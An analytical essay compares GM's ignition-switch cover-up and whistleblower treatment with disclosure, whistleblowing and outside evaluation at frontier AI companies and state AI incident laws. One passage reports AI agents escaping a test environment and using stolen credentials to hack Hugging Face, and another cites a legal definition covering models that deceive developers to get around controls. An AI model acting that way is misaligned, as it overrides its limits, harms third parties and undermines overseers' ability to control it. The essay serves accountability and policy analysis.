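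That autumn GM moved Kelley again, to a "special assignment" that he said came with no responsibilities. He sued in January 2003 under a Michigan law protecting whistleblowers. GM denied the allegations and argued that he had suffered no harm because he still had the same pay and benefits. The court closed the case in 2004 after his lawyer missed a hearing. Kelley stayed at GM, but a former colleague said he no longer had a career there.

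Steven Oakley, who took over Kelley's small-car job, later said he did not push hard on safety because of what had happened to Kelley. He also told Valukas that he felt pressure to describe problems as matters of convenience. Oakley wrote "stall" into the draft bulletin on the switch as an indirect attempt to raise the alarm.

Kelley's complaints were about fuel leaks, not the switch, and much of his story comes from his own lawsuit, whose claims no court tested. GM also carried out both recalls he had wanted. But the effect on Oakley, the quality manager who dealt with the Cobalt's stalls in 2005, depended on whether he believed GM had punished Kelley, not on whether it had.

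### Who knew what, and when

A third explanation is that each team had part of the answer and nobody had the job of putting the parts together. This could have happened without a rogue engineer or a plot. Senator Dean Heller told the Senate hearing that GM "didn't understand how its own car was built". Tim Murphy, who chaired the House hearing, thought the facts "far more troubling than a cover-up" and blamed "silos", among other things.

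In the early years, knowledge of the defect appears to have been scattered across GM. Internal documents show that some employees understood by 2001 that the airbags would not work if the switch slipped out of the Run position. The engineers who handled the stalling complaints in 2004 and 2005 were not thinking about the airbags. GM's lawyers had files on the crashes but no measurements of the switch.

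However, GM was already withholding information from NHTSA in 2005. It admitted in the Statement of Facts that the manager of Product Investigations ordered the word "stall" left out of that year's bulletin to avoid NHTSA's attention, although he knew customers would use the word, so a dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. The omission was deliberate, but it concerned stalling, and there is no good evidence that the manager knew about the airbag problem at the time.

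From 2009 the teams were less separate. That May, the supplier of the airbag computer told GM that the computer in a fatal Cobalt crash had recorded a status of Off, which might explain why the airbags failed. A product investigator, an in-house lawyer and the engineer tracking such crashes all attended the meeting. They had not yet connected the problem to low torque, but GM assigned no one to look for the cause for another two years. Valukas's description of people who felt no urgency fits this period best.

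The prosecutors' account is stronger for the period after spring 2012. By then the same small group knew about the switch, the airbags and the deaths, and lacked only an explanation for why newer cars were safer. They lost that excuse in April 2013, when DeGiorgio confirmed that the older and newer switches differed. He said he told his boss and another supervisor, who advised him to leave it to the legal department. GM then waited for its outside expert, and its own investigator paused his work.

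The criminal case settles little about what happened before 2009. GM went through bankruptcy that year, and in the agreement that resolved the case, the new company did not accept responsibility for what the old one had done.

### Whether cost mattered

Cost clearly mattered in 2004 and 2005, when GM rejected repairs for lack of a business case. In the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*, an official who oversaw the government's bailout funds said GM had refused a better key costing less than a dollar "because of the cost". That explanation is a little too simple, because the engineers also objected that the available repairs would take too long, and they did not think safety was at stake.

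Kelley testified that when he asked for a recall of the leaking TrailBlazers, a product investigator told him it would be "way too expensive". The investigator denied resisting a recall and said that GM never allowed staff to show costs when deciding on a safety recall. Both could be partly right, because a rule that keeps cost out of safety decisions does not stop people from considering cost when they decide whether something is a safety problem.

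Cost explains much less of GM's conduct after 2012. Some staff wanted an affordable repair, but GM estimated in late 2013 that replacing the switches would cost about a twenty-fourth of what it later forfeited. The records from those months mostly concern preparing for questions from NHTSA, the press and customers. Prosecutors alleged that GM's staff feared harm to its business, which is a broader worry than the price of a part.

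### What NHTSA could have found

NHTSA had many of the clues. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Inadequate Data and Analysis Undermine NHTSA's Efforts* (2015) counted 9,266 consumer complaints about the recalled cars between 2003 and February 2014. In September 2003 the driver of an Ion reported that a knee against the keys had shut off the engine three times, twice at 65 miles per hour. NHTSA's contractors filed the complaint partly under headlight switches. In June 2005 a Cobalt owner sent the agency a letter whose diagnosis began, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

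NHTSA's best chance to catch the defect came in 2007, when two of its employees read the file containing the Wisconsin trooper's report. One made no note of the switch, and the other saw that it had been in Accessory but decided that the airbags had failed because of the delay between the car's first and final impacts. A separate investigation for NHTSA also named the switch as a possible cause, but the defects office said its staff never reviewed that investigation.

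In September 2007 a NHTSA screener proposed investigating airbag failures in Cobalts and Ions, citing 29 crashes and four deaths. A panel rejected the proposal in November without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had misunderstood how airbags worked and thought these had not deployed because the drivers wore no seat belts and the cars had left the road. An investigator had also found that the complaint rate was similar to that of comparable cars, but the documents on individual crashes were much more informative than the rate. NHTSA's head of enforcement wanted the office to "jump on" the problem. The screener assigned to monitor it left in 2008, and nobody took over.

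NHTSA was badly equipped to screen for defects. By 2014 one employee was sorting about 330 complaints a day in roughly half his working time. Three of the people screening airbag cases had no training in airbags. In 2012 GM began sending most of its documents in a newer Microsoft Word format that NHTSA's software could not read. Before the recall, staff read only one of 13 later field reports that may have described the defect.

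GM made the defect harder to find by the way it classified incidents. It filed one employee's account of a knee shutting off the engine as an engine cooling problem and a similar account as an electrical fault. It classified the Wisconsin deaths as involving none of the listed parts, although the trooper's report in the same file blamed the switch and the airbags. NHTSA had the power to inspect carmakers' records but had never used it to check such reports, and its head of defect investigations said the agency relied on an "honor system".

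NHTSA could probably have found the defect in 2007 with the information it already had. The agency had no commercial reason to hide the defect, yet it missed the connection too, which supports the idea that a danger can go unnoticed without any plot when knowledge of it is divided. NHTSA's failure does not excuse GM's silence after spring 2012, when GM had made the connection and NHTSA had not. The auditors did not examine whether GM had told the agency everything it should have.

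NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations, including one to train the staff who screen for defects. Eight months later, in a follow-up to an earlier audit, the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2016) found that the agency had written a training plan for its investigators but had not carried it out.

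## How far the comparison with AI companies holds

Hardly anyone has applied the ignition switch case to AI companies in print, so readers have to judge the comparison on its merits. The argument for it is that people who work on a dangerous product usually see the danger first, but their company's habits can stop their warnings, and outsiders cannot inspect the product well enough to find the danger themselves. If this is also true of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, then their employees need protection when they report a danger, and the law should require the companies to disclose what they know.

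The GM case only partly supports the first step. GM's engineers noticed the stalls, but a state trooper linked them to the airbags and a plaintiff's expert discovered that the switch had been changed. These outsiders had a wrecked car to examine and a switch to take apart. Outsiders can do much less with an AI model. They can test one that a company has released, but they need the company's permission to examine one that it is still training or uses only internally.

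Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the law should protect insiders who speak out about commercial algorithms, because trade secrecy shields many of these algorithms from scrutiny. The article was about discrimination, whose victims may not know that anything has happened to them. A woman who is never shown a job advertisement on Facebook does not know she missed it, whereas a Cobalt driver at least knew that the engine had died. The public therefore depends on insiders even more with AI than it did with GM's cars.

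### Whether employees can speak up

In 2024 the most obvious obstacle to speaking out at OpenAI was the agreement that staff were asked to sign when they left. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, describes how the company pressed them to promise never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance and forecasting, refused to sign when he left that spring, and could have lost nearly $2 million, about 85% of his family's net worth.

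After Vox exposed the agreements in May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said he had not known about the threat to cancel people's shares. Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved it. OpenAI said it had never cancelled anyone's shares and never would, and promised to remove the ban on criticism from its standard exit agreements.

On 4 June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing bans on criticism, set up anonymous reporting,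 support open criticism and not retaliate against staff who disclosed confidential information about risks. Six of the 13 signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and pointed to an anonymous hotline it had opened that April.

GM's habits had built up over decades, but AI companies can develop similar problems sooner. OpenAI was less than ten years old in 2024, and it seems to have used these exit agreements since 2017. A written contract is at least easier to find and remove than a habit. OpenAI has since published a policy that forbids retaliation, although AIWI warns that the policy's protections may not be legally binding and that the policy does not clearly separate the people who handle complaints from the company's executives.

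OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is harder to judge. In July the company disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to hack Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers. It brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later OpenAI fired Jasmine Wang, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact for the investigation.

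OpenAI said "a thorough investigation" had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no details of what the researchers had done. In the Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), published by ABC News, Korbak said that talking to METR was his job and that OpenAI had told him the problem was how he communicated with it.

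Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a fuller version in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They wrote that the company was still developing its policies for the investigation while Korbak was working on it. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. He said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for that access to be removed, but the IT staff didn't do it. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

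Much depends on whether OpenAI's rules were as clear as it says, and it has not published the evidence that would settle this. Even by the researchers' own account, though, OpenAI fired them for ordinary work that it abruptly decided was misconduct, not for revealing a hidden danger.

The firings could make other staff keep quiet, whoever is right. At GM, Courtland Kelley's successor believed the company had punished Kelley for pressing for recalls, so he kept quieter himself. Korbak and colleagues feared the same at OpenAI, where staff who didn't know what the offence was might avoid anything that could resemble it. They gave no example of someone who had already kept quiet. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings as a pretext to end its work with METR, but in November the company named METR as one of its outside assessors.

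Many AI employees do speak in public. In July 2026, the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. One early count found that 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it, and Fortune (2026) put the number of signers above 1,200. Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee, gave his name and job title when he warned of a "deadly race" towards a point where AI improves itself like a runaway nuclear chain reaction. In 2024, by contrast, four people at OpenAI withheld their names when they asked for the right to warn others.

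But the statement is weak evidence about the kind of warning that failed at GM. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Anthropic endorsed it as a company. Employees need little courage to sign a statement their bosses have signed. The statement also concerns a danger the whole industry shares, whereas a GM engineer would have had to tell managers that one of their own products was unsafe.

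People who give less welcome warnings have often left their company or are leaving it. Most of the named signers in 2024 were former employees. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. The speaker of New York's city council then asked him to testify, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Such warnings can have an effect, and Reuters' *'AI could kill all humans'* (2026) reported that US lawmakers called for new rules that month after an Anthropic researcher went public.

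AI leaders talk openly about the technology's risks, whereas GM's senior executives did not know about the switch for years. The years when nobody at GM connected the evidence are therefore a poor model for a broad danger that every AI executive has heard of, such as loss of control over AI. They may still be a good model for a specific fault that only one team knows about.

Leaders who know of a danger may also fail to act on it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus that AI may soon need to slow down, and a belief that no company can risk doing so alone. From outside, agreeing on the need but not slowing down could look much like the GM nod, although competition would be the cause. GM's silence for 20 months after spring 2012 is also relevant, because its staff knew of the danger by then.

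### What companies tell outsiders

GM later had a disclosure failure involving AI. In October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, GM's self-driving subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged the victim along the road. Cruise's first report to NHTSA left out the dragging, according to Everything PR, a public relations trade site that treats the crash and the ignition switch as part of a pattern of poor disclosure. The site puts the federal penalties at $2 million, about 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. Cruise faced heavier consequences than the fines. California suspended its operations in October 2023, Cruise's chief executive resigned, and GM stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024.

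Cruise published an investigation report that blamed poor leadership, weak coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, according to Fortune (2024). The report concluded that Cruise officials had not meant to deceive regulators but that their first disclosures were inadequate. Valukas similarly found serious failures at GM but no plot. Cruise was also a young technology business, which further weakens the idea that only old companies behave this way. But GM owned Cruise, so the case cannot show how an independent AI company would behave. A crash on a city street is also much harder to conceal than a fault in a model that only employees use.

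The closest case at a frontier AI company concerns how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies watch this closely because the speedup could produce dangerous abilities before anyone has learned to control them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR read a private version that was worded less certainly. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two, and Anthropic thought it more likely too high than too low but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

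In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, and found it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early warning threshold. A second METR assessment, released the same day, 5 November, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

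On 10 November Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Anthropic therefore did not concede in the filing that the August report had been wrong.

In August, the public got a more reassuring version than the one inside Anthropic, which faintly resembles GM's removal of the word "stall" from its 2005 bulletin. But Anthropic had told the public that its research was speeding up, and the argument was over a small difference in the estimate. Anthropic also gave the private version to the people who noticed the gap, which GM did not do for NHTSA, and they published their criticism within three months.

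Anthropic kept more control over the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That worry is reasonable, since faster rivals would make the race worse, but the redactions leave readers to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR did have the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The terms of an earlier review of another part of the August report restricted Anthropic less. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication altogether, although it redacted nothing.

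More than 100 researchers and other specialists had asked for stricter terms in September. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for outside evaluators to keep full editorial control, have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Valukas's law firm would not have met the second condition because it had worked for GM for years. A company's right to redact is hard to reconcile with full editorial control.

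OpenAI has also begun to give outside evaluators access, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as the first assessors. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but many safety researchers think the pilot falls far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). NHTSA had the legal power to inspect carmakers' records but never used it to check their reports on deaths. The AI assessors are more willing to investigate, but they can do so only if the company invites them.

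### A danger without a specification

GM had a written minimum torque of 15 N-cm for the switch, a part that its engineers could test with fishing scales, and records of many crashes. Many AI risks are disputed or have not yet hurt anyone. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' policies for managing catastrophic risks. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. An AI employee who thinks a model is dangerous may therefore have no number to point to, and a manager who disagrees may be right, or at least honest. This is the biggest weakness in the comparison, and it makes concealment much harder to prove.

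However, the specification did little to protect GM's customers, because staff wrongly recorded that the switch met it. The more important question was whether a stall was a safety problem, which no torque measurement could settle. AI companies constantly have to make this kind of judgement with less to measure, so they have more room to choose the label that suits them. They may also be unable to wait for the equivalent of crash files. Stelling and colleagues point out that some AI harms could be irreversible or global, which would leave no chance to learn from accidents as older industries did. Some harm has already occurred, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

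Defenders of AI companies can fairly say that the companies publish a good deal about their risks, including these policies. A study scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's, at 34%. Seven of the companies scored zero on internal audit. It was often unclear who had the final decision or a veto, a problem similar to the one in the GM committees that handled the switch. The scores are low partly because the criteria come from industries with decades of practice. The study also graded what companies promised in writing, not what they did, and GM's written procedures had also looked conscientious.

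### What starts the clock

GM's five-day reporting deadline started only when the company itself decided that a defect was about safety. Under the new state AI laws, an event triggers the deadline. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours, according to the trade news site The Paypers (2026). California's definition includes deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model. It also includes cases where a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

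A company can delay a decision more easily than an event, so under a rule like this, which is triggered by an event, GM could not have waited for three vice-presidents to declare a defect. But someone still has to recognise that the event has happened. GM reported deaths in its cars to NHTSA, yet it classified the Wisconsin crash as involving none of the listed parts. Someone at an AI company will likewise have to decide whether a model's odd behaviour was deception, and whether it raised the risk "materially".

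Incident rules also don't cover dangers that a company has noticed but that have not yet led to an incident, such as research speeding up faster than expected. For these dangers, SB 53 relies mainly on the companies' published policies, which must cover models used only inside the company. A company can be fined up to $1 million per violation for breaking its policy, but one that has promised only to "consider" a pause is unlikely to break that promise. Stelling and colleagues also note that the law leaves unclear what counts as a violation.

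SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would go further, according to AIWI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and Congress has not yet passed it. The bill would override confidentiality agreements that stop employees from reporting AI dangers in good faith, let employees sue in federal court instead of going to private arbitration, and award double back pay to those who suffered retaliation. These protections would help someone in Kokotajlo's position more than someone in Kelley's. Kelley could already sue under a state law, and double back pay would do little for an employee who keeps his salary but no longer has any real work.
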